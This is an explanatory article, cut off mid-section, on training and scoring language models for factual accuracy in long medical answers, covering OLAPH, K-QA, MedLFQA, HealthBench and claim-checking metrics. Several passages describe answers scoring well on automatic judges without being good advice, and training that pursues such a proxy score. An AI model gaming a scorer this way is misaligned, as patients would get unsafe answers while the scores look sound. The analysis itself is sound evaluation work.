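# Reducing factual errors in long medical answers by training language models on automatically scored samples

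## Long answers to patients' questions and the errors they contain

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT write text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People who ask them about an illness or a drug usually get a long-form answer, a paragraph or more of free text that makes many separate claims, some of which may be false. One way to reduce these errors is to have the model write several answers to the same question, score each for accuracy with a second program, and train the model to write more like the answers that scored well. In *OLAPH*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) developed a medical version of this method for fairly small models, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

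Many people ask chatbots about their health, and the number is growing. OpenAI reported on July 23, 2026, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. The company's count in January was 230 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). In a March poll reported in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots this way find the information helpful, according to a June survey of 3,488 adults that Yam (2026) describes in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. But information that people find helpful may still be inaccurate, and most patients are in no position to check it. Manes, Ronn and colleagues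 (2024) warned in *K-QA* that all the models they tested might give dangerous advice in subtle ways that ordinary users would not notice.

### A question about a missed dose

Patients' questions tend to be short, and good answers tend to be much longer. Manes and colleagues collected 1,212 questions that people had asked doctors on K Health, an online clinic. The questions averaged 10 words, and the careful answers that doctors wrote to 201 of them averaged 89 words.

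Jeong and colleagues use the patient question "And what happens if I miss a dose of Saxenda?" as a worked example. Saxenda (liraglutide) is a daily injection for weight loss. The reference answer is about 110 words long. According to it, patients who miss a dose should take it the same day, as soon as they remember, and take the next day's dose as usual. They should never take an extra or larger dose to catch up, and they should contact their healthcare provider if they have gone three days or more without the drug.

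Even here, the right answer depends on where and when the patient asks. Under the February 2026 revision of the US drug label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Saxenda, a patient who misses a dose waits for the next scheduled one. After a gap of more than three days, the dose restarts at 0.6 mg, a fifth of the full dose, and rises again over several weeks to limit stomach and bowel side effects. The European label, in the EMA's *Saxenda EPAR product information*, lets patients take a missed dose within 12 hours of the usual time. The reference answer is therefore closer to the European rule than to the current American one.

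A multiple-choice exam would be much easier to mark than long written answers. A question might describe a patient who forgot yesterday's injection and offer four options, one of them "take the next dose as usual". A model can score the point by recognising that option or by ruling out the other three, without writing any of the answer itself. The exam therefore doesn't test whether the same model, writing freely, would mention the three-day rule that the patient never asked about, or would invent a side effect.

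In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86%. The best model scored 42% on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a test in which physicians wrote down what a good response must do and must avoid. The first score is the percentage of correct options and the second measures performance against a physician's checklist, so the drop doesn't measure lost knowledge. The models also ranked in a markedly different order on the two tests, which is better evidence that the exam is a poor guide to which model writes the better answer. These were 2025-era models, and scores on open-ended health tests have risen since. For example, OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a professional version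 of HealthBench.

### Factual hallucination and its neighbours

A factual hallucination is a claim that an answer states as fact but that is false or has no support in medical knowledge. "You can safely double your next dose of Saxenda to make up for the one you missed" is one, since both labels forbid it. "Missing one dose sets your weight loss back by nine days" also counts because nothing supports the figure, even if no study refutes it. The patient can't tell it from a claim backed by evidence.

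An answer can also fail by leaving out something vital. "Just take your next dose as usual" is sound advice after one missed day, but for a patient who has been off the drug for a week, it omits the need to restart at a low dose. A checker that looked only for false statements about single missed doses would pass it. In *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a review of the field, Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that omissions and false reassurance can have lopsided consequences for patient safety. For example, a missing warning may do far more harm than an unnecessary one.

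An answer can also contradict a document that the user supplied. Suppose a patient pastes in the European leaflet, says today's injection is two hours late, and asks what the leaflet advises. "Skip this dose and wait for the next one" contradicts the leaflet, but it is what the American label advises. Agreeing with a given text is therefore not the same as being true, which matters for any automatic check that compares an answer with a reference.

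Answers can also include facts that are true but do not help the patient. For example, "Keep unused Saxenda pens in the refrigerator" is correct but useless to someone who forgot an injection.

Real answers often mix these failures. Jeong and colleagues give an example from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after a first round of their training. A patient who takes Zyrtec for allergies asks whether they can also take hydroxyzine. The answer opens with "Hydroxyzine is a diphenhydramine", but these are two different antihistamines. It then lists the conditions that each drug treats, most of which is true but irrelevant, and never addresses whether the patient can take hydroxyzine with Zyrtec.

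Evaluations do not always separate the categories either. The same researchers had three medical experts compare pairs of answers on nine criteria. One criterion covered only omissions, but another was for which answer had more content that it shouldn't, whether inaccurate or irrelevant. A vote on that criterion doesn't show whether the content was false and dangerous or merely irrelevant.

### Precision and recall

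Two fractions, borrowed from the study of search engines, put numbers on the difference between saying false things and leaving things out:

- precision = true claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = needed points that the answer makes ÷ all needed points

The Saxenda reference answer has five must-have statements, which an answer must contain to be medically accurate. The reply "Saxenda is a prescription drug for weight loss" makes one claim, which is true, so its precision is 100%. It contains none of the five statements, so its recall is zero, and the patient still doesn't know what to do. The reply "Do not take an extra dose" also has 100% precision, and its recall is 20% because it contains one of the five. A much longer answer might make twelve claims, of which five are the must-have statements, four are other true facts and three are wrong. Its recall would be 100%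 and its precision 75%. Whether it is better than the short replies depends on what the three errors are.

Precision is also undefined for some very short replies. "Ask your pharmacist" makes no factual claim, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and whoever designs the metric has to choose a score for such replies. A high score rewards a model for avoiding the question.

Both fractions are only as reliable as the list used to calculate them. An answer that exactly followed the current US patient guide for Saxenda would make four of the five must-have points and miss the one about taking the forgotten dose the same day. Its recall would be 80%, even though it gave an American patient about the best advice available. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the medical knowledge in their question set was fixed at one point in time and may become outdated.

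### How training shifts a model's answers

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question *x* and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer *y*:

π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

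This formula has no term for truth. A false sentence can have a high probability because it resembles many sentences in the training text. Sha and colleagues likewise write that next-token prediction allows flexible, fluent text but does not guarantee factual consistency.

Deterministic decoding picks the most likely token from such a distribution every time, so the same question always gets the same answer. Temperature sampling instead draws each token at random, after raising the probabilities to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "take your next dose" a model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.6, "now" 0.3 and "twice" 0.1. At τ = 1 these probabilities are unchanged, and "twice" is drawn one time in ten. At τ = 0.5 it is drawn about one time in fifty. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes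 deterministic decoding.

Jeong and colleagues generate six answers to each question, one at temperature 0 and five at temperature 1. The training depends on variation among the six. If one of them includes the three-day rule and avoids the false claims, the model can already produce a good answer, and training only has to make that answer more likely. This kind of training cannot reinforce a fact that never appears in any sample. The researchers expect this problem with models below 7 billion parameters, whose samples may not contain a proper answer at all.

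Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to make chosen answers more likely. Developers collect questions with answers worth imitating, then adjust the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*) for those answers. It is a standard step in adapting general models to medicine. The answers can come from doctors or from a stronger model, but in OLAPH the model learns from its own highest-scoring sampled answer to each question.

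That requires a reward, a number that is higher for better outputs and that training tries to raise. Having doctors grade thousands of answers in every round would be slow and expensive, so another model scores the answers automatically. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the accurate and useful advice people actually want. An answer can score well without being good advice, even before any training on the score. In the OLAPH experiments, LLaMA2 did surprisingly well on the automatic measures before such training, but the researchers found that its answers were mostly repetition, which they suspect had inflated the scores.

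Training that pursued the proxy without restraint could make this much worse, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In its general form, training then tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *r* is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it was at the start, and β sets the price of drift. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the answer has to earn at least 2.3β in extra reward to be worth the move. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, including the bad ones. A small β lets it travel further towards whatever the judge rewards.

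Developers start with a set of patients' questions and sample several answers to each from the model. An automatic judge scores every answer, adding credit for needed points and deducting it for false claims. The developers first use supervised fine-tuning on the best answers to teach the model the task. They then sample again, pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and includes the restraint on drift. The updated model answers the questions again, the judge scores the new answers, and the training is repeated until the scores stop improving.

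## Scoring an answer against statements written in advance

To calculate an answer's recall, someone first has to list the points the answer needs to make. Manes and colleagues had doctors write such lists for K-QA. A program can then compare thousands of new answers with the list at little cost, but it checks only for the points on the list.

### How doctors wrote the K-QA statements

Many messages in K Health's chats between patients and doctors are about billing or delivery, and others make sense only to someone who knows the patient. Simple software removed most of these and left about 26,000 questions. Medical professionals read them and kept the 1,212 that a doctor could answer without knowing anything else about the patient. "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" met that standard, but "Can this allergic reaction be related to my age?" would not. The rule makes answers easier to compare,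 but it excludes cases where the best reply begins by asking the patient something.

Six doctors wrote the 201 answers in plain language, and another doctor reviewed their work. They had unlimited time and could consult medical references, but not language models. The work took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000 at average US pay, or roughly $130 per answer.

A different group of six doctors then broke the answers into statements, each a single fact that a reader can judge on its own. GPT-4 drafted the statements and the doctors corrected them, producing 1,589, or about eight per answer. The same doctors agreed on which statements were must-have (892) and which were nice-to-have (697). Breaking up the answers and sorting the statements cost about $3,500. Writing good answers was the expensive part, which helps explain why later researchers used a model to write them.

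The statements need careful wording. For a question about treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes, the doctor recommended either of two classes of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but never both together. If each class had its own statement, an answer recommending both would get full marks even though the advice is dangerous. The K-QA guidelines therefore put such alternatives in one statement, and they keep any condition in the same statement as the advice that depends on it. Items that matter independently, such as two vaccines for a trip to Brazil, get separate statements.

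### The two scores

The scoring rests on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. An automatic judge takes the answer and one statement at a time and picks one of three labels: the answer entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither (usually because it doesn't mention the matter). Two fractions follow from the labels:

- comprehensiveness score = must-have statements that the answer entails ÷ all must-have statements
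- hallucination score = statements of either kind that the answer contradicts ÷ all statements

Jeong and colleagues subtract the second from the first, in percent, and call the result factuality. It runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination score is adapted from the one used by Manes and colleagues, who counted contradicted statements without dividing by the length of the list and reported the number per hundred answers. Their lowest rate, 15.4, equals about 31 contradictions across 201 answers, or 2% of the 1,589 statements. Anyone comparing results from the two papers has to convert them to the same scale first.

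Suppose a patient asks what to do about a small burn on the hand, and doctors have prepared six statements. The four must-have statements are to cool the burn under running water, not to put ice on it, not to burst any blisters, and to see a doctor if the burn is deep or larger than the patient's hand. The two nice-to-have statements are that paracetamol can ease the pain and that small burns usually heal within two weeks. A model answers:

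"Hold the burn under running water, but don't use ice. If blisters form, pop them to let the fluid out. See a doctor if the burn is deep or bigger than your hand."

The answer entails three of the four must-have statements, so its comprehensiveness score is 75%. It contradicts one of the six statements, so its hallucination score is 16.7%. Its factuality score is 75 − 16.7 = 58.3.

Now suppose the model adds five false claims: that twice the packet dose of paracetamol is safe, that a burn protects against tetanus, that dairy foods delay healing, that sunbathing speeds it up, and that burns heal faster on the left hand. The claim about paracetamol could kill someone. But none of the five entails or contradicts any of the six statements, so the answer still entails three of the four must-haves, contradicts one of the six statements, and scores 58.3. Its precision falls from 75% (three of four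 claims correct) to 33% (three of nine).

The hallucination score is therefore much narrower than its name suggests. Manes and colleagues describe their version as similar to precision, and an empty answer does get a perfect result under both. But the score's denominator is the doctors' list, whereas precision and metrics such as FActScore start from the answer's own claims. Doctors can also catch unexpected errors by reading the whole answer. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), doctors compared long answers in pairs for correctness, helpfulness, harmfulness and bias. Each new comparison takes a doctor's time, which prepared statements are meant to save.

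The weights are also crude, because they don't reflect how serious a mistake is. In the burn example, an answer would lose 25 points for leaving out the advice on blisters and another 16.7 for telling the patient to pop them. A contradiction about healing times would also lose 16.7. With a list of twelve statements, each of these mistakes would lose only 8.3. One real K-QA answer claimed that there were no known major interactions between the drugs Buspar and Zoloft, while the doctor's statement warned that combining them may raise the risk of a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome. That counts as one contradicted statement, the same as a trivial slip. Manes and colleagues give a general formula in which every statement can have its own weight, but their two metrics use it only to ignore nice-to-have statements in the comprehensiveness score.

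Even with these flaws, the comprehensiveness score measured more than answer length. Google's Bard wrote 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the doctors, and covered 62.5% of the must-have statements. GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt had the best result in the study, 67.7%, with answers about half as long as Bard's. All of these models are old.

### MedLFQA and its model-written references

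Two hundred answers are enough to test a model but few to train one on, so Jeong and colleagues built a larger collection, MedLFQA, from existing sets of patients' questions. Following the K-QA format, they paired each question with a long answer, must-have statements and nice-to-have statements, and used GPT-4 to write any that were missing. MedLFQA includes K-QA as a "Golden" set with the doctors' answers and a "Silver" set of questions the doctors had not answered.

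| Set | Questions | Source of answers | Source of statements | Words per answer | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveQA | 100 | Medical experts | GPT-4 | 83 | 5.9 |
| MedicationQA | 666 | Medical experts | GPT-4 | 56 | 4.9 |
| HealthSearchQA | 3,077 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 119 | 4.9 |
| K-QA Golden | 201 | Doctors | Doctors, from GPT-4 drafts | 89 | 7.9 |
| K-QA Silver | 904 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 100 | 4.4 |

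GPT-4 thus wrote the reference answers for 80% of the 4,948 questions and the final statements for 96%. The human answers may be less reliable than they seem. Jeong and colleagues credit the LiveQA and MedicationQA answers to medical experts, but Manes and colleagues say the answers in both sets were retrieved by keyword matching.

If GPT-4 made a mistake in a reference answer, the mistake could become a must-have statement, and a model that got the fact right would lose points for contradicting it. MedLFQA's usefulness therefore depends on the quality of GPT-4's answers and statements. Jeong and colleagues give an argument that each is good enough.

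Three doctors from Seoul National University Hospital compared GPT-4's answers with the K-QA doctors' answers. They preferred GPT-4's reasoning and judged that its answers left out less, included less irrelevant content and were less likely to cause harm. This is decent evidence that GPT-4's answers to such questions were usable, at least by the standard of doctors' answers.

The three doctors reportedly agreed 98% or 99% of the time on every criterion, but the standard for agreement was loose. The researchers counted the doctors as agreeing if at least two of them made the same choice from three options: one answer, the other, or a tie. Three people choosing at random would meet that standard 78% of the time. The sample form in the paper also pairs a question about whether dementia is inherited with two answers about the antidepressant Lexapro. This mistake may be only in the figure, and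 Jeong and colleagues have released the comparison results, so others can check.

A preference for an answer also doesn't show that it is accurate, because an answer can be better than a doctor's overall and still contain an error. The same limit applies to newer evidence that models can match doctors at this task. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote responses to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher. I expect a model like that would write better references than GPT-4 did, but nobody used it for MedLFQA.

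Jeong and colleagues infer from K-QA that the statements GPT-4 draws from an accurate answer are probably accurate too, because doctors in K-QA changed only 6.86% of the statements GPT-4 drafted. This is reasonable, but those doctors were reviewing existing drafts, which makes it easy to accept a passable one. Manes and colleagues also used a different prompt for K-QA, with several worked examples, while the MedLFQA prompt has only one, the Saxenda question.

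K-QA Golden has one statement for every 11 words of the reference answer. HealthSearchQA and K-QA Silver, where GPT-4 wrote everything, have one for every 23 or 24 words. Even if all their statements are true, a false claim in the answer being scored has fewer of them to contradict.

The 6.86% figure also doesn't cover the choice of which statements are must-have, which doctors made in K-QA and GPT-4 made in the rest of MedLFQA. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) includes a small test of this step with a later model, GPT-4o. A medical student sorted 293 statements from the explanations to seven exam questions, and GPT-4o made the same choice for 80.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.554. This implies chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

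One student and seven questions provide limited evidence, but a disagreement on one statement in five would matter for MedLFQA because most of its questions have only two or three must-have statements. An answer that covers both of two must-haves scores 100% for comprehensiveness. If another statement that the answer doesn't cover were reclassified as a must-have, the score would drop to 67%.

### The entailment classifier

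Manes and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, and its labels matched the majority view of three physicians 83% of the time. Using GPT-4 would be expensive at the scale of MedLFQA, where scoring six sampled answers to every question takes about 147,000 comparisons between an answer and a statement. Jeong and colleagues instead trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to recognise entailment and contradiction.

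On MedNLI, a standard collection of medical text pairs with known labels, BioBERT chose the right label 85.5% of the time, against 59.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On three general collections of the same kind, BioBERT scored about 89% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 65% and 70%. The small specialised classifier was much more accurate than a far larger general model of the time, and it costs almost nothing to run.

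The comparison favors BioBERT somewhat, since it had trained on pairs from the same general collections and GPT-3.5-turbo had not. The paper is inconsistent about whether that training included MedNLI. The test pairs are also mostly short sentences, whereas MedLFQA answers are often about a hundred words long. Even at 85.5% accuracy, a single score could easily include an error. If the classifier were that accurate on MedLFQA and its errors were independent, it would label all six statements in the burn example correctly only 39% of the time.

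Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but systematic ones don't, and the published scores suggest a large systematic error. By definition, an answer neither entails nor contradicts a statement it leaves out. In the prompt that Manes and colleagues gave GPT-4, for example, an answer that lists some causes of abdominal pain does not contradict a statement that appendicitis is another. If a model covers 58% of the must-have statements, many of the rest should be omissions, and its hallucination score should be well below 42%.

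Jeong and colleagues report both scores for five models on five sets, before and after one round of training. In all 50 cases, the two scores add up to between 96 and 108. Mistral 7B on K-QA Golden, for example, scores 58.2% for comprehensiveness and 42.4% for hallucination. Manes and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B on the same questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the model contradicted under 4% of the statements. The worst model in their study contradicted about 7%.

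The most likely explanation is that the classifier, or the code around it, treats most omissions as contradictions. One of the paper's examples fits this. Asked "Can bulging eyes be corrected?", an untrained model replied only "Ref Davidson 23rd edition pg 1181". A page reference makes no medical claim, so it can neither entail nor contradict anything, and its factuality score should be 0, but the paper reports −46.67.

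If this explanation is right, the factuality score is roughly 100 less than twice the comprehensiveness score. A higher score would then mainly mean that an answer covers more of the list. It would be weak evidence that the answer contains fewer falsehoods, even of the narrow kind the hallucination score is supposed to count.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, also uses criteria that physicians write in advance, but it gives them different weights and can deduct points for specific bad advice. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, or about ten each. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved.

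Each conversation has its own rubric. A criterion can be worth up to 10 points or carry a penalty, and a judge based on GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the response meets, according to TechRound. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which used part of HealthBench to test a system for planning treatment.

A rubric for the burn question might give 10 points for cooling the burn, 5 for leaving blisters alone and 5 for saying when to see a doctor, and take away 10 for recommending an overdose of a painkiller. The model's original answer would earn 15 of 20 points, or 75%. With the claim about paracetamol added, it would earn 5, or 25%. This is clearly better than a score that doesn't change, but the penalty works only because someone anticipated that error. Adding the claim that burns protect against tetanus would not lower the score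 unless the rubric also had a general criterion for accuracy.

HealthBench also covers situations that K-QA leaves out by design. Its seven themes include emergency referrals, global health and context-seeking, where a model can earn points for asking the patient for missing information. Shah, an outside expert quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

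Doctors don't always agree on what a good response needs, so the HealthBench Consensus subset keeps only criteria that The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes as highly validated. OpenAI labels the subset as validated by two or more physicians. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on Consensus and the later o3 scored 92.8%, a gap of about 4 points. On the full test, GPT-4o scored only 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8%. Most of the difference between the two models therefore seems to lie in criteria outside the subset. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%.

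An overall rubric score combines accuracy with completeness, communication and other qualities, so it can rise without any drop in false claims. OpenAI has also published separate error rates, which are more relevant to factual hallucination. On the Hard conversations, the rate of inaccuracies fell from 15.8% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for GPT-5 with extended thinking. On the urgent cases in Consensus, the error rate fell from 20.6% to 0.4%.

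The public version of the test documented in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* uses GPT-4o mini as the judge unless the user picks another model, so its scores may not match scores assigned by GPT-4.1.

The published comparison of recent models uses HealthBench Professional, a separate test with its own physician-written rubrics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a length-adjusted score of 63.4% for that model. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1%, Claude Opus 5 56.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1%. OpenAI ran the Claude tests with its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, and Opus 5 supplied the response when Anthropic's service refused a request to Fable 5.1. Gaps of two or three points between the companies' models are therefore not strong evidence that one gives better medical answers than another.

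## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

In claim checking, a program splits an answer into atomic claims, each a single fact worded so that it makes sense alone, and looks for evidence on every one. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. This method can catch false claims that the writers of a prepared list of statements didn't foresee, such as the idea that a burn protects against tetanus. It also works on any question, because nobody has to write a reference answer first. But the score doesn't fall when an answer omits a vital warning.

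### From FActScore to web search

Suppose a model answers a question about an allergy drug with "Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that can make you drowsy. It also cures asthma." Claim checking takes five steps:

1. Split the text into claims: "Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine", "It can make you drowsy" and "It also cures asthma".
2. Reword the claims so that each stands alone, here by replacing "it" with "hydroxyzine".
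3. Search a reference collection or the web for passages that bear on each claim.
4. Have an automatic judge read the passages and label each claim as supported or not.
5. Divide the supported claims by all the claims. Two of the three have support, so the answer scores 67%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work with *FActScore*. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelance workers corrected a model's draft list of claims for each biography, and a second group compared every claim with English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the questions it doesn't refuse. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72%. These are 2023 systems, but the metric is still in use, and Jeong and colleagues chose it as a separate test of OLAPH.

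Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers automated the work. Their program retrieved Wikipedia passages and used a language model to judge whether each claim was true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the program came within 2 points of the human score. These scores are averages over many biographies, so claims wrongly marked true can offset claims wrongly marked false. The close match is therefore weaker evidence that the score for any single answer is accurate, and training on sampled answers depends on those individual scores.

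Min and colleagues state that the score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions, but medicine does not. For example, the American and European labels for Saxenda give different instructions for a missed dose. The score also gives a claim that could lead to an overdose the same weight as one about the year a drug came to market. Even whether a claim is supported can be hard to agree on. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026), which examined how clinical experts check health claims from social media, found that the claims were often too vague to judge, that experts struggled to connect them to clinical trials, and that the final verdicts were inherently subjective.

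Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE splits the text with nearly the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites claims that contain vague references, drops those that a model labels irrelevant, and then searches for evidence on the rest. FActScore has no rewriting step, so it can produce claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is.

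An unsupported claim may still be true. In a study by Song and colleagues, three people compared 320 claims with Google search results. They found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%, and the results were inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, as FActScore does. These claims would therefore score 55%, but most of the remaining 45% would be counted as unsupported because up to ten search results per claim weren't enough to settle them, not because the results contradicted them.

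### Adding a measure of recall

Claim checking would lower the burn answer's score for the five invented claims described in the previous section. But, like any measure of precision, it gives a perfect score to a short answer that makes one true point and leaves out the rest.

The biographies contain a real example of the same weakness. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, received similar FActScores because about 40% of each model's claims were supported. But Alpaca made 17 claims per biography, roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna made 46, roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

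SAFE builds the number of claims into the score. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, C is the number of all its claims, and K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should have, then:

- precision P = S ÷ C
- recall R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. With K set to 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has 100% precision but only 25% recall, so it scores 40%. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 89% despite its five unsupported claims.

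This can change which model looks best. *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64 because its answers were short, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. With K at 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped to 66.4, so the score depends heavily on the choice of K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that all the tested models made in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses GPT-5 as its judge, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Both methods make K depend on which models are tested.

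This kind of recall also measures only the number of true statements. An answer about a missed injection could reach K with true statements about storage, needle disposal and the history of the drug, without warning the patient against doubling the next dose. F1@K penalizes short answers, but detecting that omission would still require a prepared list of points the answer should cover.

### A dose that depends on the kidneys

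Biographies consist largely of facts that hold without conditions. Medical advice often doesn't. Imagine a drug whose label gives a standard dose of 400 mg three times a day and halves it for people with kidney disease. A model writes: "Adults with normal kidney function can take 400 mg three times a day." This is true. A splitter that aims for the smallest possible claims might produce:

- "Adults can take 400 mg of the drug three times a day."
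- "The dose requires normal kidney function."

The first claim is false as a general rule, since some adults need half as much. The second can't be verified because it's unclear which dose or drug it refers to. A strict checker would give the original sentence a score of zero, even though it is true.

A lenient checker wouldn't solve the problem. It might find the standard dose on the label and pass the first claim. But if the model had written the dangerous sentence "Adults with severe kidney disease can take 400 mg three times a day", the splitter could produce exactly the same first claim, and the lenient checker would pass it again. Once the splitter drops the condition, even a skilled checker can't tell the safe sentence from the dangerous one.

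In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) report a real case in which splitting a sentence that began "If the tests are rare" produced a mixture of incomplete claims and claims that were not in the original. To prevent this, they designed a splitter for medical answers that keeps a condition in the same claim as the advice that depends on it. The doctors who wrote K-QA's statements followed the same rule. For the kidney example, the splitter should produce a single claim that repeats the whole sentence and names the drug.

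A splitter can also miss advice. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore, their alternative to SAFE, to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips advice, fiction and opinion. That rule suits most text, but taken literally it would discard the entire burn answer, which consists of four instructions, including the harmful one to pop blisters. A medical splitter has to turn instructions into checkable claims, such as "People with burns should pop their blisters".

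Even a complete and correct claim can be wrong for the person asking. If a patient has said they are on dialysis, the sentence about adults with normal kidneys is still true but gives them the wrong dose. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore had annotators label each passage twice, once as a general statement and once for the patient in the question. The two labels differed for 124 of 2,524 passages (4.9%), mostly in answers about detailed clinical cases.

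### The choice of evidence

The simplest way to check a claim is to ask a language model whether it is true, without giving the model any evidence beyond what it learned in training. In the FActScore experiments, this method greatly overestimated accuracy. ChatGPT, judging from memory, gave InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, a score of 82%, compared with 42.5% from human judges. When ChatGPT was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

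The choice of collection to search may matter less for general knowledge. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE for questions about people, places and other objects from 38 topics. Across answers, the two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The counts therefore tended to rise and fall together, but the two versions may still give different scores.

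Scores for medical answers seem to be more sensitive to how they are computed. Huang and colleagues tested MedScore on AskDocsAI, a collection of answers to medical questions, with three sources of verification. The score changed significantly with the source, the splitter and the language model. So a statement such as "80% of the model's medical claims are correct" is hard to interpret without knowing which source, splitter and language model were used, and scores from papers that made different choices shouldn't be ranked together.

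In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) used the web to check answers to more specialised questions. They had GPT-4 write exam questions from 2,519 biomedical research papers, then removed questions that made sense only alongside the paper. This left 8,573 questions in 29 categories, from anaesthesia to surgery. One question is how often cystic lymphangioma, a benign growth of the lymph vessels, occurs in live births and where in the body it usually appears. Few patients would ask this, but such questions test knowledge that ordinary health questions rarely require.

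GPT-4o split each answer into claims, which a small Llama model with access to web pages then labelled. GPT-4o also scored highest, with 93.7% of its claims correct, in answers about twice as long as those of the other models. Among the Qwen-2 models, the score rose from 76.1% at half a billion parameters to 88.7% at 7 billion, but only to 90.0% at 72 billion. If that pattern holds more widely, using bigger models removes the remaining errors only slowly.

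It is less clear how far these percentages can be trusted. Two people also scored 99 of the answers by hand, using reliable biomedical sources, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automatic ones. The automatic scores therefore accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. One reason, which Seo and colleagues noticed, is that the people read the neighbouring claims when a claim was unclear on its own, whereas the automatic checker tended to call such a claim false or unknown. An "unknown" label also removed the entire answer from the average. The researchers justify their splitter by showing that it produced about as many claims per answer as a person did, but this doesn't show that the claims were the same.

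More recent results suggest that searching has become less important, at least for strong models. Iqbal and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 working from memory with a version that could search Google and PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for up to five rounds. The two were almost equally good at finding false medical statements. Searching helped mainly by letting the checker abstain. When the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts, accuracy on false statements improved, but 39% of the passages went without a verdict. A judge used in training could similarly skip answers it can't assess.

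### How small a claim should be

All of these systems depend on an early decision about how finely to cut the text, and researchers disagree about it.

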